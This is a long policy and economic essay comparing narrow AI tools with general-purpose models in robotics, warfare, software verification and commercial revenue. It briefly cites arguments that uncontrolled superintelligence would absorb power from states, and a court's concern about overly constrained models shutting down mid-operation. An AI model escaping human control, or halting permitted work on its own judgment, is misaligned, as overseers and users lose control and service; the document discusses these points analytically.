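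General-purpose language models can now direct robots too. In Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), each model controlled a simulated humanoid in ten household and industrial tasks. It practiced each task five times and could keep only the notes and code it had written. It then attempted each task in ten new scenes with different rooms and lighting. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts. Five practice runs are very few compared with hundreds of human demonstrations, but a simulation leaves out some of what goes wrong with real objects.

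Anthropic found that language models mostly fail when they control a robot's joints directly, but do much better when they supervise a controller already trained to move the robot. A narrow tool for walking or gripping may therefore remain useful inside a general-purpose robot.

### Reliability, cost and range

The systems with the widest range are generally the least reliable. The success rates below come from different tasks, and companies measured several of them on their own products, so small differences between rows are not meaningful.

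| System | Range of the test | Success rate | Speed or cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse picking robots | Picking and moving varied goods | Over 99% | Close to human speed or faster |
| Sunday's Memo | Folding nine types of garment | 99.1% | 2 min 13 s per fold |
| Apollo 2 at Mercedes-Benz | Sorting metal brackets | 96% | Not disclosed |
| Apple's humanoid system | Combinations of several tasks | 70% | Not reported |
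| GPT-6.2 Astra | Ten tasks in simulation | 61% | Not comparable |

Running a large model can also be expensive. In *Modern LLMs as robot control policies*, Toropov (2026) tested an earlier model, GPT-6 Astra, on a real two-armed robot for the data company Toloka. The model succeeded in 90% of attempts at an object-selection task, compared with 30% for conventional control software, but each attempt cost about $5. A worker who earns $30 an hour and takes ten seconds to pick up an object costs about 8 cents per object. If prices kept falling 13-fold a year, as Epoch AI estimated for AI in general, the robot's cost per attempt would drop to about 38 cents after one year and 3 cents after two.

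Doing more kinds of tasks can lower a robot's cost per task, just as higher volume does in a factory. Suppose a household robot costs $20,000 and lasts five years. If it only folds laundry for an hour a day, it costs about $11 per hour of use, not counting repairs and electricity. If it also cleans and tidies for two more hours a day, it costs less than $4. Rivière and Denain think a robot priced at about $20,000 could find a large market if it folded laundry and cleaned with better than 90% reliability.

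### Where narrow machines are enough

Narrow machines are enough for physical work that is done in large volumes and either happens in a controlled place or is valuable enough to justify years of development. This includes mass production, much of warehousing, driving, and some household chores, since robot vacuum cleaners and lawn mowers are already a $10 billion market.

How much general-purpose robots could add is uncertain, even in factories. In one view that Rivière and Denain describe, manufacturers have already divided their work between narrow machines and human judgment, so more dexterous robots would add little. The opposing view is that flexible robots would bring automation to small workshops that can't afford a custom production line. The bracket example supports the second view, but only if retraining a robot becomes as cheap as the example assumes. At present, several weeks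 of training for one sorting job would be far too expensive for a batch of 500.

Narrow machines fall furthest short in repairs, construction and general housework, because the jobs are varied and each is too small to justify its own robot. People can still do this work, as the human-completion premise assumes, but better factory machines won't help them do it faster or more cheaply. The loss would be greatest where workers are already scarce, as in American construction, and for disabled people who need help at home.

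A narrow-only boundary would exclude most of the robots that might fill this gap, because their developers build them from general-purpose models. A no-agents boundary would give up more of AI's value here than in medicine or office work. A doctor can act on a chatbot's advice, but advice is little help to a person who can't lift a saucepan, and nobody can approve each movement of a robot's fingers. A no-AGI boundary would allow a household robot, because it could be very useful while being far less capable than a human expert.

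## Military advantage from specialized and general AI

Armed forces care mostly about being stronger than their rivals, so the military value of AI depends on who else has it. If two hostile countries both buy better drones, neither may be safer. A country could therefore lose very little by keeping to a narrow-only boundary if every other country did too, and a great deal if it did so alone. The evidence is also poorer than in medicine. Governments keep much of it secret, and most of what they publish comes from the forces that use the systems or the companies that sell them.

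### What specialized systems do

Project Maven, which the US Defense Department started in 2017, is probably the best-known military use of narrow AI. Its software picks out vehicles, buildings and other objects in images from drones and satellites, so analysts don't have to search every image themselves. In *Building the Tech Coalition* (2024), Emelia Probasco of Georgetown University reports that an Army corps using Maven needed about 20 people to match the most efficient targeting unit of the Iraq War, which had more than 2,000.

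That would be a hundredfold reduction in staff, but the estimate comes largely from the corps and reflects exercises rather than a war. Some of the reduction probably came from putting maps, messages and sensor data into one program, which doesn't require AI. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that Maven's recognition software identified tanks correctly about 60% of the time, and under 30% in snow, compared with 84% for the corps' soldiers. The software's main benefit was speed, and people still had to catch its mistakes.

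In Ukraine, both sides jam the radio links between drones and their pilots. Narrow vision software can keep a drone on course after the link fails. In a report for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, Kateryna Bondar (2025) estimates that autonomous navigation raises a drone's success rate from 10–20% to 70–80%. At the midpoints of those ranges, an army would need about 1.3 drones per success instead of nearly seven, so the software would be worth about as much as a fivefold increase in drone production. But Bondar relied heavily on Ukrainian officials, soldiers and manufacturers, who have reasons to present the technology favorably. Both armies also avoid jamming without AI, by steering drones through long fiber-optic cables.

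The public evidence on other uses is weaker still. Israel's Iron Dome calculates where a rocket will land and ignores those headed for open ground. Israel says it intercepts around 90% of the rest, but some outside physicists dispute this, and the system relies heavily on conventional radar and trajectory software. Predictions of when aircraft parts will fail should be easy to evaluate, but the US Government Accountability Office found in 2022 that the armed services weren't consistently tracking the results and had made limited progress with such forecasts, despite well over a decade of official support. In 2023, AI software flew a modified F-16 in practice dogfights against a crewed one, with safety pilots on board. The Pentagon's research agency called the tests a success but didn't say which plane won.

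Each of these systems does one kind of job, so a narrow-only boundary allows them. It would also allow a drone that chooses its own targets, for the same reason it allows a driverless car. People who want to ban autonomous weapons would need a separate rule.

### General-purpose models at the Pentagon

The Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, began using Anthropic's Claude in connection with military operations in 2024, according to a court order quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). In July 2025, the department awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. That December, it launched GenAI.mil, a chatbot service for its roughly 3 million military and civilian staff, starting with Google's Gemini.

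Amodei said in February 2026 that the department used Claude for intelligence analysis, simulations, operational planning and cyber operations. Like office work, these tasks are varied and hard to specify. A no-agents boundary would allow much of this work, as long as people decided what to do with the results.

It is unclear how much the models improve military decisions, because the contracts and the number of users measure demand rather than results. Their mistakes may also be harder to catch than Maven's. An analyst can check whether an image contains a tank by looking at it, but has to read all 400 reports to properly check a summary of them.

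### The dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic loosened its terms for national security customers but still prohibited using Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) recounts what followed. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. On February 24 he gave Anthropic three days to accept such a term, and it refused. In early March he declared Claude a supply-chain risk, and the department ordered its removal within 180 days. OpenAI made a deal with the Pentagon hours after the government moved against Anthropic, according to Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026).

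Anthropic argued that AI isn't yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that domestic surveillance violates fundamental rights. Hegseth argued that a supplier's restrictions could compromise military operations. The courts have disagreed about the government's response. In August, a federal judge in San Francisco ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its views, but accepted that the Pentagon may choose its own suppliers.

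In September, an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation under a different law. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the majority took seriously the danger of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during an operation. In October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, which was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

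Anthropic's rule on weapons works like a no-agents boundary that applies to only one purpose. Claude could help people plan an attack but couldn't carry one out alone. Its rule on surveillance is different, because a model that only answers questions could still help officials monitor millions of people. None of the boundaries discussed here would prevent that.

The Pentagon clearly wants general-purpose models without a supplier's limits. But the dispute over Claude is poor evidence of how much better these models are than narrow tools, because the Pentagon could replace Claude with another general-purpose model. Narrow tools can lead to such conflicts too. Google chose not to renew its Maven contract in 2018 after thousands of employees protested.

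### The analogy with electricity

Ding and Dafoe (2021) argue in *Engines of Power* that analysts pay too much attention to AI weapons. They compare AI to electricity as a general-purpose technology, one that spreads across many sectors, keeps improving and prompts further inventions. In their view, such a technology changes military power through many separate improvements and a more productive economy, and its largest effects take decades.

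In the late 19th century, many people expected electricity to produce war-winning weapons. One magazine still predicted in 1911 that waves of electricity would destroy everything in their path for hundreds of miles. The uses that mattered were less spectacular and included searchlights, telegraphs, radio, and systems for firing all of a ship's guns together. Even Bradley Fiske, a leader of the US Navy's effort to adopt electricity, wrote in 1904 that radio had no military use.

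Progress was slow partly because armed forces had to reorganize. The US Navy took about 15 years to integrate radio, because senior officers saw it as a threat to their authority on board. Radar didn't become important until the 1940s, more than 50 years after Heinrich Hertz discovered the physics behind it. Meanwhile, electricity was transforming factories. Electric motors supplied less than 5% of the power in American manufacturing in 1899 and 55% in 1919. Britain had 154 military planes when the First World War began, and its factories were making 30,000 a year by the time it ended.

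Ding and Dafoe also argue that countries with a strong civilian industry in the technology benefit most. The Russian navy jammed Japanese radio as early as 1904, but Russia had no leading electrical companies and too few trained engineers. At the Battle of Tannenberg in 1914, its army lacked the equipment and skills to encrypt its messages, so the Germans could learn its marching orders. They took about 100,000 Russians prisoner.

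To check whether Russia was behind in everything, Ding and Dafoe also examine its record on submarines, which required a narrower set of skills. Russia came much closer to Britain in submarines. However, the two technologies weren't fully separate, since Russian submarines depended on German engines. Ding and Dafoe acknowledge that one historical case can't establish a general rule.

If AI follows the same timetable, starting with the deep learning advances of the early 2010s, its largest military effects might not arrive until around the 2050s. Ding and Dafoe accept that countries may now adopt technology faster. The Pentagon went from its first operational use of Claude to a chatbot for its whole staff in about two years. But a military can have a technology long before it uses it well, as the US Navy did with radio.

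This theory gives a country some reason to think it could rely on narrow tools for a while, but not indefinitely. If general-purpose AI made a rival's industry grow one percentage point faster each year, that industry would be about 5% larger after five years than it would otherwise have been, and 28% larger after 25. Letting only the armed forces use general-purpose AI wouldn't solve the problem, because they would still depend on civilian companies and engineers who had never worked with it.

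### The case for a decisive lead

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argues nearly the opposite in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He expects AI systems to automate AI research and produce much better systems, which would then do decades' worth of military research in a few years. He compares the result to the 1991 Gulf War, in which a coalition with weapons a generation ahead of Iraq's won quickly and lost few soldiers. On this view, a lead of even a few months could be decisive.

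Electricity is a weak guide if he is right about what AI can automate. Engineers had to redesign factories one at a time to make good use of electric motors. General agents might do much of the equivalent work themselves, including rewriting old software and planning new supply chains. Ding and Dafoe mention autonomy as a way in which AI differs from electricity, but they don't work out how it would change their timetable.

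AI agents would still have to wait while an army tests a new weapon, builds it in large numbers and trains people to use or maintain it. A country that is behind in AI might also have nuclear missiles on submarines, which would deter an attack unless its rival could find nearly all of the submarines. Aschenbrenner thinks superintelligence might overcome even this deterrent, but he is speculating about weapons nobody has designed.

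The belief that a rival will gain a decisive lead through AI is dangerous even if it is wrong. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, argues that a state with this belief would probably try to sabotage the rival's AI projects first.

In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre replies that uncontrolled AI would "absorb, rather than bestow, power", so the race between the United States and China would determine which of them loses power to superintelligence first. This holds only if such systems can't be controlled. If one country could control them, Aschenbrenner's argument would count against a no-AGI boundary as much as against a narrow-only one.

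### Cyber defense as a test case

Computer security is a good place to compare these arguments, because new software can be produced without a factory. It is also part of Aguirre's alternative to an AGI race, an "Apollo project" for trustworthy AI. The project would improve formal verification and use AI tools to rewrite a nation's software so that people could verify its security.

Formal verification is a mathematical proof that a program has a certain property for every input in a stated range, whereas ordinary testing tries only some of those inputs. Such proofs used to require years of expert work. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) gives the example of seL4, the core of a secure operating system, which took 20 person-years to verify.

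In October 2026, Anthropic and its partner Theorem announced that Claude had proved security properties for 123 open-source libraries, packages of code that many programs share. The proofs ran to 180 million lines, according to Smith (2026) in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*. While writing them, Claude also found bugs that had gone undetected for years.

EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the guarantees cover 239 test programs built from the libraries, which is narrower than "123 secure libraries" might suggest. Each proof shows that a program will finish without crashing or misusing memory on any input under 64 megabytes, within a mathematical model of one type of chip and operating system. A program that meets this standard could still have other security flaws, such as sending a password to the wrong person.

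In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026), who work for a verification company, make the general point that a proof covers only its own model and specification. They say that deciding what to prove has become the bottleneck now that AI can write the proofs. So even here, the specification premise holds only after someone has done the difficult work of defining "secure".

Claude could do this work despite making mistakes because a small, conventional program checks every proof, so nobody has to read 180 million lines. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, explains that the checker rejects invalid proofs and makes the AI try again, which is why it doesn't matter if the model sometimes writes nonsense.

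Bug reports have no such checker. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* reports that an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, flagged 23,019 possible flaws in 281 open-source projects. By late May 2026, outside security firms had reviewed 1,900 of them and confirmed 91% of those, but only 97 fixes had reached the software. The human-completion premise therefore looks doubtful where a person has to check the result, though it looks safe where a machine can.

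Aguirre can fairly count the proofs as a success for controllable tools, since people chose the goal and a checker constrained the output. But the proofs don't support a narrow-only boundary, because Claude is a general-purpose model. A specialized system might have done the same work, but it would have needed to understand ordinary code and repair bugs as well as write proofs.

A no-agents boundary is harder to apply because a regulator would have to decide whether a model that tries one proof after another without supervision is acting on its own. Requiring a person to approve each attempt would make a project of this size impractical. Letting the model run on an isolated computer, where it can only submit proofs to the checker, would preserve most of the benefit and seems much safer than giving it access to the internet.

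The same abilities help attackers. Anthropic says it didn't train Mythos Preview specifically to break into software. The skill came from general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy, which also made the model better at repairing flaws. Anthropic points out that security tools have historically helped defenders more than attackers. That may be true again, but Anthropic has a commercial interest in the claim because it sells the model. The small number of fixes suggests that attackers could have the advantage for some time, since they need only one of the flaws that defenders have yet to repair.

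### Keeping to a boundary when rivals don't

A country that allowed only narrow tools would have to defend itself against attackers using general-purpose models. It could get some protection by installing open-source libraries that others had verified, and it could check any published proofs itself, because a proof checker isn't a general-purpose model. But it could hardly send its classified software abroad for verification, and it would depend on other countries to keep the public libraries up to date.

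Countries sometimes give up a weapon without waiting for their rivals. President Nixon renounced biological weapons in 1969, three years before the treaty that banned them. The Soviet Union signed the treaty and secretly expanded its program, yet the United States didn't suffer a military defeat as a result. It had nuclear weapons for deterrence, and its generals didn't think biological weapons were very useful in battle. General-purpose AI would be much harder to give up, because armed forces already want it for everyday work and the civilian economy would have to do without it too.

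The case for restraint also depends on which systems a country gives up. If Aguirre is right that nobody could control AGI, a government gains nothing by building it first, so it has a reason to hold back even if its rival doesn't. That reason doesn't apply to the general-purpose models that now summarize reports and prove software secure, because people can mostly control them. A government could agree not to build AGI out of self-interest and still regard limiting itself to narrow tools as unilateral disarmament.

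An agreement between rivals would remove much of the disadvantage, but each side would want to check that the other was complying. Training the most powerful models takes enormous data centers that are hard to hide, and Aguirre proposes building security mechanisms into the chips. Inspectors might be able to enforce a ban on AGI this way. An agreement that allowed only narrow AI would also have to cover general-purpose models that anyone can already download and that a government could keep on an ordinary disk.

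## Where AI's commercial value has come from

Narrow machine learning has made money for more than three decades. In 1992, the software company HNC launched Falcon, which used a neural network to spot stolen credit cards. By the 2010s, companies were using similar methods to choose the ads, search results and videos that most internet users saw. General-purpose models became a large business only after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022.

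The commercial value of narrow machine learning is hard to compare with that of general-purpose models because the companies that profit most from narrow machine learning rarely sell it. They sell ads, films and deliveries, and the software makes those somewhat more profitable. OpenAI and Anthropic sell access to their general-purpose models.

### How ad ranking makes money

When someone searches Google or opens Instagram, software runs an auction for the ad space. Advertisers often pay only if the user clicks, so the highest bid isn't always the most profitable. Suppose a shoe shop bids $2 per click and 1% of users would click its ad, while a hotel bids $1 and 3% would click. Over 1,000 views, the shoe ad would bring in $20 and the hotel ad $30. To earn the extra $10, the platform has to predict who will click, which it does with machine learning. The task fits the specification premise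 extremely well, because clicks are easy to count and users supply billions of examples.

Google took in about $295 billion from advertising in 2025, and Meta about $196 billion. Only part of that $491 billion can be credited to narrow AI. Newspapers sold ads without machine learning, and both companies would still sell many ads if they ranked them by simpler rules. Someone who searches for "plumber near me", for instance, has already revealed what she wants. In the example above, machine learning adds $10 rather than $30.

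Some spending on search ads buys the advertiser almost nothing. *Consumer Heterogeneity and Paid Search Effectiveness* (Blake, Nosko and Tadelis, 2015) reports an experiment in which eBay stopped paying for ads on searches that included its own name. It recovered 99.5% of the lost clicks through unpaid search results.

### Estimates of what machine learning adds

Netflix has published one of the few estimates that isolate the contribution of narrow AI. In *The Netflix Recommender System* (2015), the executives Carlos Gomez-Uribe and Neil Hunt wrote that recommendations influenced about 80% of the hours people watched. They thought personalization and recommendations together saved the company more than $1 billion a year, mainly because fewer subscribers cancelled. That was roughly 15% of Netflix's 2015 revenue of about $6.8 billion, so crediting the software with 80% of revenue would have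 overstated its value more than fivefold. However, the executives didn't publish their calculation, and they were describing their own product.

*The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues, 2025) estimates that people would watch 12% less on Netflix if it recommended whatever was most popular. They would watch only 4% less if it used matrix factorization, a standard method from the 2000s that infers each person's tastes from the viewing of similar people. The older method would therefore provide about two-thirds of the current system's gain over recommending whatever is most popular.

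Meta reported that GEM, a large model for ranking ads, raised conversions (purchases, sign-ups or other actions an advertiser wants) by 5% on Instagram and 3% on Facebook in the second quarter of 2025. If ad revenue rose in proportion, the model would add $6–10 billion a year in revenue. Such gains compound, so ten successive improvements of 4% would raise revenue by 48%. But Meta has no obvious reason to announce failed upgrades, and it hasn't published what it would earn without any machine learning.

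The figures for fraud and logistics are smaller or less informative. Visa said it stopped $40 billion of attempted fraud in the year to September 2023, but simpler rules would have caught some of that. The US Treasury specifically credited machine learning with helping it recover $1 billion from check fraud in the 2024 fiscal year. The delivery company UPS expected its route-planning software, ORION, to save $300–400 million a year, which was less than 1% of its revenue. ORION relies more on conventional optimization than on machine learning.

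### What OpenAI and Anthropic earn

Anthropic overtook OpenAI in quarterly revenue in 2026. The table shows both companies' results for July to September. OpenAI's figures come from investor documents and unnamed sources, according to *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026). Anthropic's come from the prospectus for its stock market listing, as summarized in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026).

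| July–September 2026 | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $10 billion | $17 billion |
| Growth since the previous quarter | Almost 50% | 47% |
| Operating result before stock-based pay and other adjustments | $10.9 billion loss | Profit of 15% of revenue |
| Operating result after them | $13.5 billion loss | $0.6 billion loss |

OpenAI gets about half its revenue from consumers and half from businesses, and it has more than 100 million paying users, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI第三季度营收首次达100亿美元，环比增长近50%* (2026). It also sells advertising and security products. Anthropic depends more on businesses. MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026) reports that most of its revenue comes from charging for tokens, the small pieces of text that a model processes, and a smaller part comes from subscriptions. Tully's *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (2026) counts 11,900 customers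 that each bring in over $100,000 a year, up from 950 in September 2025. Rijo's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* (2026) notes that Anthropic has no advertising business.

Coding is one of the main products AI companies sell. In February 2026, Anthropic said that its programming agent, Claude Code, had annualized revenue of more than $2.5 billion, out of $14 billion for the whole company. Many programmers also use Claude through other companies' software, so coding's full share was probably larger.

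Anthropic's and OpenAI's revenue figures aren't directly comparable because the companies record some partner sales differently. Mills (2026), in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*, gives the example of a customer who pays $100 for an AI service through a cloud provider such as Amazon. Anthropic records the full $100 as revenue and lists the provider's cut as an expense, while OpenAI records only its own share of certain partner sales. If the provider keeps $20, Anthropic reports $100 in revenue and OpenAI reports $80, although each company ends up with $80.

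OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $50 billion by its own method of counting revenue and $70 billion by Anthropic's. If the same ratio applied to the whole quarter, OpenAI's $10 billion would be $14 billion by Anthropic's method, much closer to Anthropic's $17 billion.

Annualized revenue is a loose measure. Companies usually calculate it by assuming that sales over a short period will continue at the same pace for a year, according to *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026). OpenAI ended September at a rate of $50 billion a year, even though four quarters like the one it had just finished would bring in $40 billion. Two months later the rate was still about $50 billion, 20% below what the company had expected.

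OpenAI's revenue doesn't show whether the benefits of its products exceed their costs. A customer who pays $20 presumably gets at least $20 of value, but OpenAI spends more than $2 for every dollar it takes in, and some of that spending is on future models. Anthropic comes much closer to covering its costs. Over the first nine months of 2026 it lost $1.26 billion on $33.2 billion of revenue, before interest and changes in the value of its debt. But it has also committed to spend about $895 billion, mostly on computing, and it will owe much of that even if demand is lower than expected.

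### Which kind has earned more

OpenAI and Anthropic, the two leading sellers of general-purpose models, together took in $27 billion in the third quarter, or $108 billion at a yearly rate. That is about 22% of what Google and Meta earned from ads in 2025. Narrow AI at Google and Meta alone therefore brings in more than OpenAI and Anthropic do only if machine learning is responsible for more than 22% of those ad sales.

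The available evidence doesn't settle which is true. Applying Netflix's 15% would give $74 billion. Ten successive improvements of 4% would account for about 32% of the final revenue, or $159 billion. Neither percentage measures ad ranking as a whole. The comparison also leaves out a lot on both sides, including Amazon's and TikTok's recommendations and the general-purpose models that Google and Microsoft sell.

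Revenue from general-purpose AI needs a similar discount, because some customers could have used a narrow tool instead. An estimate that subtracts what Google would have earned without machine learning should also subtract Anthropic's revenue from work that narrow tools could have done.

Computing power is also a poor guide to where the value has come from. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI used only 20–30% of the world's AI computing power in 2025. Some of the rest went to ranking ads and videos, but Google and Meta also used some of it to build general-purpose models.

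### What users gain beyond the price

Users can gain far more than companies earn. The 2024 estimates described at the start imply about $14 of consumer surplus from generative AI for every dollar of American revenue. That ratio probably doesn't hold for 2026, because businesses now provide much more of the revenue. No comparable survey measures what businesses gain.

Services that rely on narrow machine learning can also produce a large surplus. In *Using Massive Online Choice Experiments to Measure Changes in Well-Being*, Brynjolfsson, Collis and Eggers (2019) asked Americans how much they would want to be paid to give up various free services for a year. The median answer was $17,530 for all search engines and $322 for social media. The median for chatbots in the 2026 study was $11.40 a month, or about $137 a year.

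This doesn't mean search ranking is worth over 100 times as much as chatbots. People were valuing search engines as a whole, including the web pages they lead to, and a search engine with mediocre ranking would still be very useful. The researchers also collected those answers in 2017, when people couldn't use a chatbot instead.

Some narrow AI may leave its users worse off. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2023) found that American college students would have to be paid about $59 to give up TikTok for four weeks if their friends kept using it, but would pay $28 on average to have everyone at their college, including themselves, give it up. Many apparently used it mainly because others did. TikTok's recommendation software is very good at holding users' attention, which earns TikTok money whether or not they are glad the app exists.

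Aguirre and other supporters of narrow tools promise cures, clean energy and better science, and hardly anyone would count better-targeted ads among those benefits. Revenue from the ad business shows that narrow AI can be extremely profitable, but it is weak evidence that narrow AI can deliver what people hope for.

### McKinsey's split

*The Economic Potential of Generative AI*, published by the consultancy McKinsey in June 2023, is one of the few reports that estimate the value of generative AI separately from that of earlier kinds. It put the potential value of older AI and data analysis at $11.0–17.7 trillion a year, and estimated that generative AI would add $2.6–4.4 trillion, or 15–40%. The 15% is the lowest addition divided by the highest starting value, and the 40% is the highest addition divided by the lowest starting value.

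McKinsey's analysts began with 63 ways for companies to use generative AI, such as drafting replies to customers. They estimated how much each could raise productivity and compared the gain with what companies spend on that kind of work. In customer care, for example, they put the gain at 30–45% of current costs. For older AI, they updated a 2018 analysis that used a similar method.

On these figures, older AI would provide about 80% of the combined value. McKinsey also made a broader estimate that included time saved on work outside the 63 uses. This raised the value added by generative AI to $6.1–7.9 trillion and lowered older AI's share to roughly two-thirds.

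The 80% is weaker support for narrow tools than it appears, because the older category was very broad. In McKinsey's 2018 analysis, neural networks accounted for only about 40% of the value. The rest came from other techniques, including ordinary statistics that few people would call AI. The 2023 estimate also came only seven months after ChatGPT's launch, before companies could buy agents that write software for hours at a time.

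McKinsey's analysis was weak evidence even for its time. It described what might be possible if companies adopted the technology widely, without giving a probability. Outsiders couldn't check many of the judgments behind it, and McKinsey earns money by advising companies on AI, so it gains when they believe the potential is enormous.

Companies still seem far from that potential. In McKinsey's own survey, *The State of AI in 2026*, only 37% of companies reported that AI had any effect on their operating profit, about the same share as a year earlier. The question covered narrow and general-purpose AI together and relied on managers' impressions. Managers may miss a small gain or credit AI with one that had another cause. But if AI were already producing trillions of dollars of profit, most companies would probably see some of it.

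### Why past revenue can't give the future share

Narrow systems had a long head start. Google and Meta spent two decades building audiences and signing up advertisers, while Anthropic had almost no revenue before 2023. The difference in their revenue today partly reflects how long each business has existed.

Growth rates point the other way, but they are just as unreliable. OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was about five times what it was a year earlier, while Google's and Meta's ad sales grew by roughly 15% in 2025. If both rates continued, the two AI companies would overtake Google's and Meta's ad businesses within two years. But OpenAI's annualized revenue barely changed in October and November, and Anthropic's quarterly growth had already fallen from 144% to 47%. Price cuts also make growth harder to interpret. Nolan reports that lower prices and discounts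 cost Anthropic about $600 million of revenue between the second and third quarters, and its customers presumably benefited from paying less.

The two kinds of business are also merging. Meta describes GEM as a foundation model and trains it at a scale similar to large language models. It would still count as narrow here, because it learns from ads and users' behavior and only helps rank ads. Google's search engine has used language models to interpret some queries since 2019, and it now answers many questions directly with Gemini. A narrow-only boundary would exclude those answers, so not all of Google's future ad revenue can count as narrow. OpenAI sells ads in ChatGPT. A narrow system could choose which ad to show, but people use ChatGPT for its general-purpose model.

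Revenue also doesn't show how much a no-agents boundary would cost. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) attributes the growth partly to agents that automate customers' work, along with new models and lower prices. An agent that works for hours can use far more tokens than a person asking questions, so agents could account for a large part of Anthropic's revenue too. If agents were unavailable, some of those customers would go back to using the same models as assistants and keep paying, though probably less.

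## Whether AI's value depends on generality

Many economists think AI is becoming a general-purpose technology, like the steam engine or electricity. The term means that the technology has uses across the economy, even if each product built on it does only one job, as an electric toaster does. AI's value therefore need not come from general-purpose systems such as ChatGPT, which can each do many different tasks.

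### How general-purpose technologies spread

The economists Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg set out the theory of general-purpose technologies in 1995. A technology meets their test if it is widely used, keeps improving, and leads to new inventions in the industries that use it. Paper clips fail the test because they lead to few new inventions, even though nearly every office has them.

A general purpose technology and the inventions that use it create a feedback loop. A better electric motor makes it worthwhile for a manufacturer to design an electric washing machine. Washing machines then increase motor sales, which makes it worthwhile to improve the motor again. Goldfarb, Taska and Teodoridis explain in *Could Machine Learning be a General Purpose Technology?* (2022) that most inventions raise productivity once, while this loop can raise it several times.

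The loop usually runs too slowly, because neither side receives the full benefit of its investment. Suppose a better motor would cost $10 million to develop and bring $30 million in benefits, with $22 million going to appliance makers and their customers. The motor maker would get back only $8 million, so it wouldn't develop the motor. Appliance makers have the same problem, because part of the benefit of a new washing machine goes to the motor maker and, once motors improve, to every other company that uses them. The companies could agree to share the costs, but a motor maker can't negotiate with firms that haven't yet thought of a use for its motor.

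If AI works this way, the market will supply too few narrow tools, and some that would be worth more to society than they cost may go unbuilt. Public money can fill some of the gap, as it did for the archive of protein structures used to train AlphaFold. A company with a general-purpose model has less of this problem because it can charge for every use of the model, including uses it did not foresee. Investors may therefore prefer general-purpose models even where narrow tools would serve the public equally well.

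### One technology, many narrow machines

People first used electricity mainly for street lighting and street railways. Washing machines, vacuum cleaners and reorganized factories came later, and according to Goldfarb and colleagues, most of the productivity gains came from these later innovations. Electricity was general because engineers could put a motor into almost any machine, even though each machine did only one job.

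Machine learning can be general in the same way. Developers have used similar methods to build separate systems that read mammograms, forecast floods and rank ads.

Goldfarb and colleagues looked for signs of a general-purpose technology in 202 million American job postings from 2010 to October 2019. They compared 21 technologies, including machine learning, robotics, blockchain and 3D printing. They measured how widely industries used each one with a Gini coefficient, which is 0 if every industry has an equal share of the technology's postings and 1 if a single industry has them all. They treated the number of research jobs that mentioned the technology, and the share of its postings that were for research, as signs of continuing improvement. They also calculated a Gini coefficient for research jobs alone to gauge whether many industries were inventing things with the technology.

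In 2019, machine learning had the most research job postings of the 21 technologies, and they were the most evenly distributed across industries. It ranked about fifth for general use. These results only rank the technologies, since nobody knows what score makes one general-purpose. Job postings also show what companies hope to do rather than what they achieve.

The data end three years before ChatGPT, when most commercial machine learning was narrow. Machine learning already looked like a general-purpose technology then, which is good evidence that such a technology doesn't require general-purpose models. But the method isn't much use for predicting which technologies will become important. It would not have singled out machine learning in 2010. In 2019, machine learning belonged to a cluster of six closely related technologies, and natural language processing, the field that soon produced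 ChatGPT, was the only one of the six with no features of a general-purpose technology.

Computers are a more awkward example for supporters of narrow tools. Offices once bought dedicated word processors, which could only edit documents, but personal computers replaced them because the same machine could also do the accounts. Phones later replaced most pocket cameras and music players. Yet most processors today are general-purpose components inside narrow products, such as cars and appliances, where they run a fixed program. A narrow-only boundary would forbid the equivalent in AI, such as the hospital X-ray system made from a general-purpose model.

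### The case for a shared model

Someone who thinks AI's value does depend on generality can accept all this and reply that a general-purpose language model, unlike a motor, can do many jobs without anyone first building a machine around it. On this view, sharing one model makes each new use cheaper, improves every use at once, and lets knowledge from one field help in another.

The claim about cost is clearly right for some tasks. *GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023) points out that translation, classification and creative writing used to require separate models, which expert engineers built with data from each field. The cost of building separate models matters a lot when there are many small tasks, as the earlier example of 10,000 tasks showed. But developing the model is only part of the cost. If a hospital tool costs $1 million to develop and $4 million to test, connect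 to patient records and teach to staff, a general-purpose model that eliminated the development cost would save only 20%. A tool for rewording emails has almost no costs besides the model, so sharing a general-purpose model would save nearly the whole amount.

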